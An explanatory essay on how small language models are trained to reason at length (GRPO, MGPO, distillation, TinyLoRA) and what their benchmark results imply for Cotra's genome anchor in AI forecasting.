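# Long reasoning in small language models and what it implies for the genome anchor

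## Background on parameters, long reasoning and the genome anchor

Long reasoning is the practice of having a language model write out its intermediate work, often thousands of words, before it gives an answer. Since 2024 developers have trained models to do this, and they report that some models with a few billion parameters now match models more than a hundred times their size on competition mathematics and programming. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) proposed the genome anchor as one of six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI ("TAI"), meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. On this hypothesis, such an AI needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, some 750 million. Small reasoning models are roughly that size, so they are a natural source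 of evidence about the hypothesis.

### Parameters, tokens and the cost of a token

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer ones, and punctuation marks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained their models on 16.2 billion words of web text, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about seven words for every ten tokens. To write an answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

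Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function. They start out random, and training nudges them over billions or trillions of tokens until the predictions are good. These numbers hold everything the model retains from training, both facts and methods. After training they stay fixed, even when the model answers a question.

Nearly all of a model's parameters are entries in matrices. The model represents the current token as a list of numbers and sends that list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies it by several matrices. In each multiplication, every matrix entry is multiplied by one number from the list, and the product is added to a running sum. That is 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token, and one with 3 billion parameters uses about 6 billion. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token because the backward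 pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much computation as this forward pass.

The rule is an approximation. Its main omission is attention, the operation that uses earlier tokens to process each new one. This matters for long reasoning because attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues put the full compute per token at 2N + 2 × layers × context × width, where context is the number of tokens in view and width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. In a model of standard proportions, N is 12 × layers × width², so attention adds a fraction of 2N equal to context / (12 × width). That fraction was small enough to ignore with the 1,024-token contexts of 2020. At a given context length, it is larger in small models because they are narrower. In a model with a width of 2,000, attention takes as much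 compute as all the parameters together once the context reaches 24,000 tokens.

The 2N rule needs two smaller corrections. Kaplan and colleagues excluded from N the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which restates the rule, this omission biases estimates for small models. Also, some large models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. The rule applies to that fraction, so using a model's total size can greatly overestimate the computation needed to run it.

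Computation per question is roughly 2 × parameters × tokens, so raising either factor increases it. A model with 3 billion parameters that writes 20,000 tokens uses about 120 trillion FLOP, not counting attention. A model with 300 billion parameters, all in use, does the same amount of computation in 200 tokens. The large model applies a hundred times as many learned numbers at each step, while the small one takes a hundred times as many steps, each of which can build on what it has already written. The two are probably not interchangeable for every kind of question. Reasoning for longer can't retrieve a fact that the model never stored in training, whereas a long calculation may depend far more on the number of steps than on stored facts.

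### One long chain or many attempts

The extra tokens can go into a single chain of thought or into many separate ones. In a single chain, the model can notice and revisit an earlier mistake because everything it has written is still in its context. Parallel attempts share nothing, and a method such as a majority vote or a verifier must then choose among their answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes parallel sampling from sequential methods, which improve an answer over repeated rounds, and from "internal" scaling, in which the model adjusts how long it reasons to the difficulty of the task. Long reasoning in small models is a form of internal scaling.

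If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k parallel attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer, and one that solves it once in ten thousand tries needs about 6,900. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes from several earlier experiments that once the easy problems are solved, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation, and performance levels off within any practical compute budget. These figures still overstate how well the method works, because pass@k counts a success whenever any attempt is correct, even if the verifier would not have picked it.

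Direct comparisons of the two approaches do not all agree, partly because they use different measures. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), a model that revised its own answers in sequence tended to do better than the same number of parallel samples, but on harder questions a mixture of the two was best. Choosing the mixture according to difficulty outperformed plain parallel sampling with up to four times less computation. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reports nearly the reverse for two reasoning models. For the same number of tokens, ten parallel solutions raised pass@k far more than repeated self-revision did, and the revisions also took more computation because of attention over the growing text. But pass@k favours separate tries almost by construction, and repeatedly prompting a model to revise a finished answer also differs from letting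 it write a long chain of reasoning, as it has learned to do.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, gave a 32-billion-parameter model between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens per problem on a set of 500 mathematics questions. A single chain of reasoning made better use of computation per token, but majority voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster, because separate attempts can run in parallel while a chain must be generated one token at a time.

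### How reasoning models arose

By 2022 researchers knew that models answer better when the prompt asks them to work step by step. Training aimed at the chain of thought itself came in 2024. OpenAI announced its model o1 on 12 September 2024 and said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught it to refine its strategies, correct its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on the AIME, an American school mathematics examination. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Most of the improvement was therefore present with a single chain, and using 64 times as much computation in parallel added nine points. OpenAI also found that accuracy rose smoothly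 with both the amount of reinforcement learning and how long the model thought. It kept the raw chains of thought hidden, but showed users a summary.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method and the models it produced. The experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) most relevant to length involved a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers gave an existing general model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for a correct final answer in the required format. They didn't reward length or supply worked examples of reasoning. Even so, the responses grew steadily longer throughout training, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Late in the run the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and length and accuracy both jumped. This is good evidence that longer reasoning and higher accuracy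 go together under this kind of training. It doesn't isolate length as the cause, because training was also changing the content of the reasoning.

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released several smaller models made by distillation, with the stated aim of giving more people access to capable AI while using less energy. It reported that they surpassed the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same models. They appealed partly because a model with a few billion parameters can run on a good laptop. They also contradicted a common belief, described by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *VibeThinker-3B*, that small models face inherent bottlenecks in difficult mathematics and programming. As further evidence against this belief, Xu, Liu and colleagues report that their own 3-billion-parameter model scored 94.3 on the 2026 AIME.

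### The tests

Five tests account for most of the scores by which developers compare reasoning models.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a qualifying round for the United States' national olympiad, meant to challenge the country's strongest high-school students. Each paper has 15 problems with whole-number answers, which a program can mark immediately. The two papers set each year contain 30 problems in total, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

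The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is a contest for high-school students, and its problems are generally harder than those of the AIME. Developers identify the edition they used by its year, as in HMMT25.

IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It scores the final answer, while the olympiad requires full proofs, so a high score on the benchmark is not equivalent to a high score at the olympiad.

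LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and runs each model's program against test cases. It adds new problems over time, so evaluators can limit a comparison to problems published after a model's training data ends. Developers usually report results on a numbered version, such as v6.

GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult, graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Both reasoning and knowledge of the science help in answering them. Xu and colleagues class it as a knowledge-intensive test, and they concede that their small model still trails larger ones on such tests. This makes it a useful control, because if long reasoning replaced parameters on every kind of task, the gap should close on GPQA-Diamond as well as on the AIME.

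### The genome anchor

Cotra wrote her report while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and circulated it as a draft. She wanted to know when an AI developer would be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. By this she meant, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in a summary of her report, a single model that would change the world's course as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were running. Nobody knew how much computation that would take. Her approach was to find quantities in biology that might stand in for the answer, such as the computation a human brain performs in growing up, or the computation in all animal brains over the history of evolution. For the hypotheses that specify a model's size she used one formula:

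Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. For a language model that is three or four words, a normal reading speed. Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds: how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.
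- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants that turn P into a number of training examples, each one horizon long. Cotra fitted them to evidence on how the data needs of existing models grow with their size, and put α at about 0.8, so that the data needed grows somewhat more slowly than the model.

H is the least familiar of these, and Cotra says it is the one she was least sure of. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that trying an hour-long task a million times takes far more compute than trying a one-second task a million times. But he adds that long tasks often break up into short ones. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay without having trained on whole essays.

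The genome anchor keeps F at 10¹⁶ and sets P at about 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes of information in the genome. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four values and so holds two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that give rise to large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and human engineers might manage a similar search. Evolution also got feedback slowly, as animals lived and reproduced, so Cotra paired the small P with a long horizon of about 1 to 32 subjective years, averaging around 5.

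Her three neural network hypotheses use the same formula and value of F but a much larger P. Existing networks performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, the single run through the layers that yields one token. Cotra estimated that a model working at human speed would need between 0.1 and 10 passes a second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react. She used these ranges to estimate P at about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the human brain has synapses. That is 400,000 times the genome figure and, with α at 0.8, requires about 30,000 times as many training examples.

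| | Genome anchor | Neural network hypothesis, long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| F, FLOP per subjective second | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| P, parameters | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| FLOP per parameter per subjective second | about 13 million | about 30 |
| Typical horizon | about 5 subjective years | about 1 subjective year |
| Median training computation | about 3 × 10³³ FLOP | about 10³⁸ FLOP |
| Cotra's weight | 10% | 15% |

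Epoch AI gives the genome anchor's median as about 10³³ FLOP, while Cotra gives 3 × 10³³. This threefold difference matters little, because Cotra put the uncertainty in the parameter count alone at about three orders of magnitude in either direction.

The third row of the table mostly explains why the figure is only 10%. Cotra distinguished a literal reading of the hypothesis from a looser one. The literal reading is that researchers could soon design an architecture with 750 million parameters that uses each of them millions of times per subjective second. She was "quite skeptical" of this. Such a design would be closer to ordinary programming than to machine learning and would require far more insight from its makers. If it were easy, researchers would already have used it to save money on training. There was also little evidence that the usual training methods could find a good solution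 for such an architecture. On the looser reading, the model is an ordinary large network, and the genome only indicates how many of its training examples must be years long. She found that more plausible, though still doubtful.

One of her objections applies to both readings. Mice have genomes of nearly the same size as ours. If the genome determined how much compute learning to learn takes, training a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games as a person does should have taken about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have cost $2.25 million at 2020 prices. Researchers could afford budgets of that order and had tried to produce such abilities, but had not succeeded.

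All these figures describe what training would have required with 2020 algorithms, and the forecast Cotra built on them has held up only in part. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, judges her central date of around 2050 to be too late and attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress. She expected training efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200% a year. The essay also identifies a break in the trend around 2024, when test-time compute arrived, but says the break was too small to explain the error and was in a quantity Cotra was not measuring.

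Cotra thought the genome anchor's 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters were improbably few because each would have to do so much work per subjective second. She derived her much larger figure by assuming a handful of forward passes in that time, but noted in a footnote that researchers can choose the number of passes. A small model that writes tens of thousands of tokens before it replies makes many passes with the same few parameters and an ordinary architecture, although at about 1.5 billion FLOP per token, a model of genome size starts far below 10¹⁶. If such a model reasons well because it reasons long, that could make a P of 7.5 × 10⁸ more believable, or it could show only that some tasks never needed a large P. It is also unclear whether the extra inference belongs in F, in H, or outside the formula, as compute used only after training.

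## How small models are trained to reason at length

VibeThinker-3B, which the Chinese social-media company Sina Weibo published in June 2026, is a useful example because its architecture is ordinary and Xu and colleagues describe each stage of its training. It began as Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a pretrained code model, and kept that model's standard design of 36 layers and a width of 2,048, as Sebastian Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*. Any differences between the two models therefore come from later training, which alternates between imitation and reinforcement learning. Much of the method comes from an earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model, which Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained for under $8,000 and describe in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*.

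### Imitating larger models

The developers start by collecting problems whose answers a program can check, namely mathematics problems with trusted answers and programming problems with reliable tests. They then rewrite these into new problems by changing the concepts, constraints or question. A rewritten problem has no known answer, so strong "teacher" models attempt it several times and their majority answer becomes the label. The developers keep several of the teachers' chains of thought for each problem so that the small model is trained on different ways of breaking it down. They throw out repetitive text, ill-posed questions, text that overlaps with the benchmarks, and any chain that ends in a wrong answer or a failing program.

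The small model trains on these chains by ordinary next-token prediction, learning to give a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. The first stage makes five passes over the whole collection, and the second makes two more over a much harder subset. For that subset, Xu and colleagues keep only chains of at least 5,000 tokens, on problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter VibeThinker fails at least six times in eight attempts. The 3-billion-parameter model therefore learns to write at length by copying the teacher before any reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's long responses emerged during reinforcement learning.

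The developers save copies of the model throughout the imitation stages and test each one on small sets of problems from each domain. For each domain, they pick the copy that finds the most valid solutions over many attempts, rather than the usual choice, the copy with the best pass@1. They then merge these specialists into one model by combining their parameters. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues divided mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and simply averaged the parameters of the four selected copies. They favor a wide range of solutions because reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model produces one.

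### Learning from a group of attempts

From here the model trains on its own attempts. The algorithm is a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem with one another. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts its answer and 0 if not. Its advantage, the number that determines how training treats it, is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

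Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers that of every token in the other six, with a cap on how much a single update can gain from changing any token's probability. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a problem, but this method uses the group's mean reward instead.

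All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so training reinforces the dead ends in a correct 20,000-token solution as much as the step that solved the problem. The method relies on repetition over thousands of problems to correct for this. Useful habits appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, while the credit and blame for other habits roughly cancel.

If all eight attempts are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight attempts are wrong. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, although generating the attempts still uses compute. Before each phase of reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues remove the problems on which the starting model scores exactly 0% or 100%.

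They also adjust the weight of the problems that remain. Their variant, MaxEnt-Guided Policy Optimization (MGPO), multiplies each advantage by

w = exp(−γD), where D = p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5)

Here p is the fraction of attempts that were correct, and D measures how far p is from 0.5. When p is 0.5, D is zero and w is 1. As p moves towards 0 or 1, w shrinks, and the constant γ controls how fast. Xu and colleagues don't give a value for γ, so the table uses γ = 2 as an illustration.

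| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Weight w at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.53 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0.25 |

The weight makes no difference in the top and bottom rows, because it multiplies zero. It matters most for problems with one success or one failure in eight attempts. Plain GRPO gives a lone success a push of 2.65, and at this γ the weight cuts that to 1.41. The developers argue that a problem teaches most when the model is most uncertain whether it will succeed. But the weight also makes MGPO learn less from rare successes, in which the model has done something it usually can't.

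The model trains first on mathematics, then on programming, and then on science questions. The verifier checks the final answer in mathematics, runs the code against tests in programming, and compares the model's answer or chosen option with the correct one in science. In every phase, the model learns only from attempts by its current version. Xu and colleagues adopted this rule because the software that generates attempts quickly and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and this mismatch could make training collapse.

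### The context window

Developers must limit the length of each attempt during reinforcement learning. An attempt that hits the limit has no final answer for the verifier to check, so it normally counts as wrong however well it was going. Suppose two of eight attempts reach the right answer within 12,000 tokens and three more would need 20,000. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, training gives those three an advantage of −0.58 and makes everything in them less likely. If the limit were high enough for those three to finish, five of the eight would be correct and the same three would get +0.77. A low limit therefore trains the model to stop early, but raising it can increase the compute each attempt uses.

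Developers often start training with a narrow context window and widen it later. The 1.5-billion-parameter VibeThinker began at 16,000 tokens and moved to 32,000, and Xu and colleagues found that this gave better reasoning for less computation. When they tried a narrow first stage on the 3-billion-parameter model, it drifted towards incomplete or overly short reasoning and never fully recovered after they widened the window. They therefore trained it with a single window of 64,000 tokens.

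They suggest that the smaller model had learned a lot of useless rambling from its imitation data, which early truncation helped remove. The larger model had learned from cleaner data, so truncation mostly cut good reasoning. This is plausible, but they call it a hypothesis and report no scores for the two schedules. The two models also differ in size and in the pretrained model they started from, and either difference might explain the reversal.

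### Shortening, self-distillation and instructions

After the model has learned to solve mathematics problems at length, another stage trains it to solve them more briefly. Wrong attempts keep their reward of 0. Among the correct attempts at a problem, the developers shift a little reward from the longer ones to the shorter ones, according to the inverse of their length. If three correct attempts take 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, their rewards change from 1 each to 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. The changes add up to zero, so the group's mean reward stays the same. No reward can change by more than 0.2, so a correct answer always earns far more than a wrong one. This removes the most obvious danger of rewarding brevity, that a model learns to give short wrong answers.

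A model trained on one subject after another can lose some of its skill at mathematics while it learns to program. Xu and colleagues address this with self-distillation. They collect correct chains of thought from the versions of the model saved after the mathematics, programming and science phases, and train a single student model to imitate all three. They favour chains to which the student assigns a fairly low probability, since it learns little from solutions it would have written anyway. They leave out the most improbable chains, which are often badly formatted.

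A final round of reinforcement learning trains the model to follow instructions. Programs check explicit requirements, such as the number of items in a list, and other models grade open-ended replies against written criteria.

As Raschka points out, the report gives neither the total GPU hours nor controlled ablations of every stage, in which the model is retrained without one stage and the results are compared. Without those ablations, nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement comes from MGPO, the shortening stage, self-distillation or the synthetic problems. Xu and colleagues also don't name the teacher models or give the number of attempts in each group. The missing names matter for any argument about small models, because some of VibeThinker-3B's ability may be a compressed copy of a much larger model's.

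### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Other experiments are needed to show what reinforcement learning contributes, which researchers have disagreed about since 2025. Some think it makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, while others think it can produce new abilities. If the first view is right, pretraining and distillation set the limit of what a small model can do, and reinforcement learning only helps the model reach it.

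Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the first view by comparing models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning, including at large values of k. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds. This happened in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

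Training can raise a model's average accuracy while shrinking the set of problems it can solve. Suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero, average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%, but the model can no longer solve B. Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern on the 2024 AIME, where the problems the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the untrained model solved. They also found that the untrained model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems, so it adds little evidence.

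AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with hundreds of tries might reach some of them by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if the chain of thought is also correct, and on this measure reports benefits from reinforcement learning at every k. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the untrained model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 school-level problems and five of six AIME problems. Those samples are small, but the programming results are harder to attribute to luck, because the untrained models overtook the trained ones there too and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Luck probably explains part of the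 pattern in mathematics but not much of it in programming.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from NVIDIA's ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. Its developers reported that prolonged training widened the range of problems the model could solve, especially on kinds of puzzles the starting model handled poorly. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the subject. The models in Yue and colleagues' experiments had already seen a great deal of mathematics and code in pretraining, so they could already produce many rare solutions that further training could remove. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) fits this explanation less well, because it finds that the usual training recipe mainly preserves the starting model's range on non-mathematical tasks too.

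Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the falling pass@256 that doesn't assume reinforcement learning can't add anything. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is indistinguishable from 1. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can keep shifting the model's probability towards a few favoured solutions and away from others. Nearly all training under GRPO is of this kind, because problems with no successes contribute nothing to training.

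The researchers tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number that it had solved at least once became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on the harder benchmarks exceeded the untrained model's.

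That last experiment is possible because it scores a wrong answer as −1 and doesn't subtract the group's mean. When all eight attempts fail, training therefore makes those attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. GRPO can't learn from an unsolved problem because it subtracts the mean, but other forms of reinforcement learning can. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same gap in the standard method, where the examples that most need new patterns of reasoning supply no reward.

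Chen and colleagues then designed a weight for each problem, as MGPO does, but with nearly the opposite shape. For pass@256 with groups of eight, their formula puts 97% of the total weight on problems with no successes, where MGPO's weight is lowest. On the 2025 AIME, their full method, which they tuned for k = 16, raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30, but its pass@1 of 9.9% was slightly below GRPO's 10.8%. MGPO's focus on problems the model solves about half the time is reasonable for a model that will answer each question once, as VibeThinker-3B usually does, even if it narrows the range of problems the model can solve over many attempts.

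None of this proves that the newly solvable problems were unsolvable before training. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training then makes it succeed once in ten, the change can look like a new ability or like better reliability, depending on how it is measured. The distinction is even less clear when a solution has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple sub-tasks that the model can already solve, so that it can combine them into solutions it could not previously produce. If a problem has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed 36%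 of the time, even though it could already do every step. Since long reasoning consists of many steps, improving steps the model can already do may be the best description of how reinforcement learning helps it.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for both sets of findings in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then trained it further with GRPO. Training on the rare digits at first widened the range of digits the network could recognise, then narrowed it as the network forgot the common ones. They find a similar trade-off in language models, where reinforcement learning leaves the internal representations close to those of the starting model and improves performance on easy problems much more than on hard ones. On their account, a model has little to forget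 in an unfamiliar field, so the benefit of learning hard problems shows up in pass@k, whereas in mathematics forgetting hides that benefit. Recognising digits is very different from reasoning in a chain of thought, but the account explains how ProRL and Yue and colleagues could both be right.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review from February, calls the debate unresolved. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that GRPO, as developers usually run it on mathematics, mostly improves reliability, and that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve when developers target problems it fails.

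Distillation is less disputed. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was well above that of its starting model at every k they measured. In a related comparison on one 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek had found that imitating R1's chains of thought produced a better reasoner than applying large-scale reinforcement learning directly. Reinforcement learning is still needed, since R1 acquired its own reasoning largely through it. These results suggest that a small model can learn many good ways of reasoning from examples, though a large model is better able to discover them.

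VibeThinker-3B is likewise trained first by imitation, which widens the range of solutions it produces, and then by reinforcement learning, which makes it produce the good ones reliably. Its most difficult abilities fit in 3 billion parameters, but if the experiments on other models carry over, it learned them more from its teachers than from its own trial and error.

### Thirteen trained parameters

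An experiment from February 2026 approaches the same dispute by asking how much reinforcement learning has to change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze every parameter of an existing model and trained only a handful of new numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it already acts most strongly. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many weight matrices can share. Thirteen such numbers, at two bytes each, take 26 bytes. They affect the whole model, but only by strengthening or weakening a few combinations of things it already does.

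The researchers trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with GRPO and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K (school word problems), the harder MATH-500, and the 2024 AIME. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 76.0 | 55.0 | 2.1 | 32.7 |
| | 16 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 37.1 |
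| | 252 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 13.3 | 45.0 |
| | all 3.1 billion | 87.0 | 69.0 | 15.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| | all 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

In the larger model, training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the average improvement from training all 7.6 billion, and training 196 produced 87% of it. The paper's headline result, 91% on GSM8K with 13 numbers, is weaker evidence than the results on harder tests, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The improvement is therefore either 15 points or about three.

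Instructions for competition mathematics can't fit in 26 bytes, so the methods must already have been in the frozen parameters, and training must have made the model use them more often. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already stored and only the style had to change, perhaps mainly by making the answers longer. A comparison with imitation supports this. With the same 13 numbers and the same 76% starting point, imitation reached only 83% on GSM8K, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Imitation trains a model to reproduce every token of someone else's solution, including details that don't matter, whereas a reward of 0 or 1 conveys at most one bit per attempt.

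For these models, the result favours the view that reinforcement learning elicits existing ability. It is much less clear how far this extends to VibeThinker-3B. In the harder runs, training responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, less than a twentieth of VibeThinker's window, and even training every parameter brought the larger model to only 20% on the AIME. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, and models from Meta's Llama family needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. These results don't show that a few bytes could replace seven passes over long chains of thought from a stronger model.

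It also does not show that reasoning needs only 13 parameters, because those 13 work by steering 7.6 billion others. The 3-billion-parameter model, with 16 such parameters, got less than a third of the improvement available to it.

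## Developers' benchmark reports on small reasoning models

Most evidence of how well small reasoning models perform comes from the companies and laboratories that train them. The table below lists ten such models by release date, with the percentage of problems each solves in one attempt. The three AIME columns are different exams, so it is safer to compare scores within a column than across columns.

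| Release | Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5B | 28.9 | – | – | – |
| February 2025 | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1.5B | 43.1 | – | – | – |
| August 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4B | – | 81.3 | 79.0 | 55.2 |
| September 2025 | MobileLLM-R1-950M | 0.95B | 15.5 | – | – | – |
| November 2025 | VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5B | 80.3 | 74.4 | – | 51.1 |
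| Early 2026 | Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | – | 79.8 | 84.0 | 62.0 |
| June 2026 | VibeThinker-3B | 3B | – | 91.4 | 94.3 | 80.2 |
| August 2026 | Spark-X2.5-4B | 4B | – | – | 90.7 | – |
| September 2026 | K2 Horizon 0.9B | 0.9B | – | 41.7 | 48.5 | 37.4 |
| September 2026 | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.7B | – | 89.2 | 90.8 | – |

The model in the first row is one of those that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) made DeepScaleR-1.5B by training that model further with reinforcement learning. The figures for the two Qwen models come from Xu and colleagues, who used them as comparisons for VibeThinker-3B.

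At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.9% to 80.3% in ten months. The pretrained model behind VibeThinker-1.5B solved only 6.7% of those problems, so nearly all of its ability on them appeared during later training. Xu and colleagues compared VibeThinker-1.5B with the original DeepSeek R1, which is over 400 times larger and came out in January 2025. The smaller model led by 80.3 to 79.8 on the 2024 AIME, by 74.4 to 70.0 on the 2025 AIME, and by 50.4 to 41.7 on HMMT25. Training makes a similar difference at 3 billion parameters. SmolLM3, a 2025 model of that size, scored 41.0 on the 2026 AIME, while VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3.

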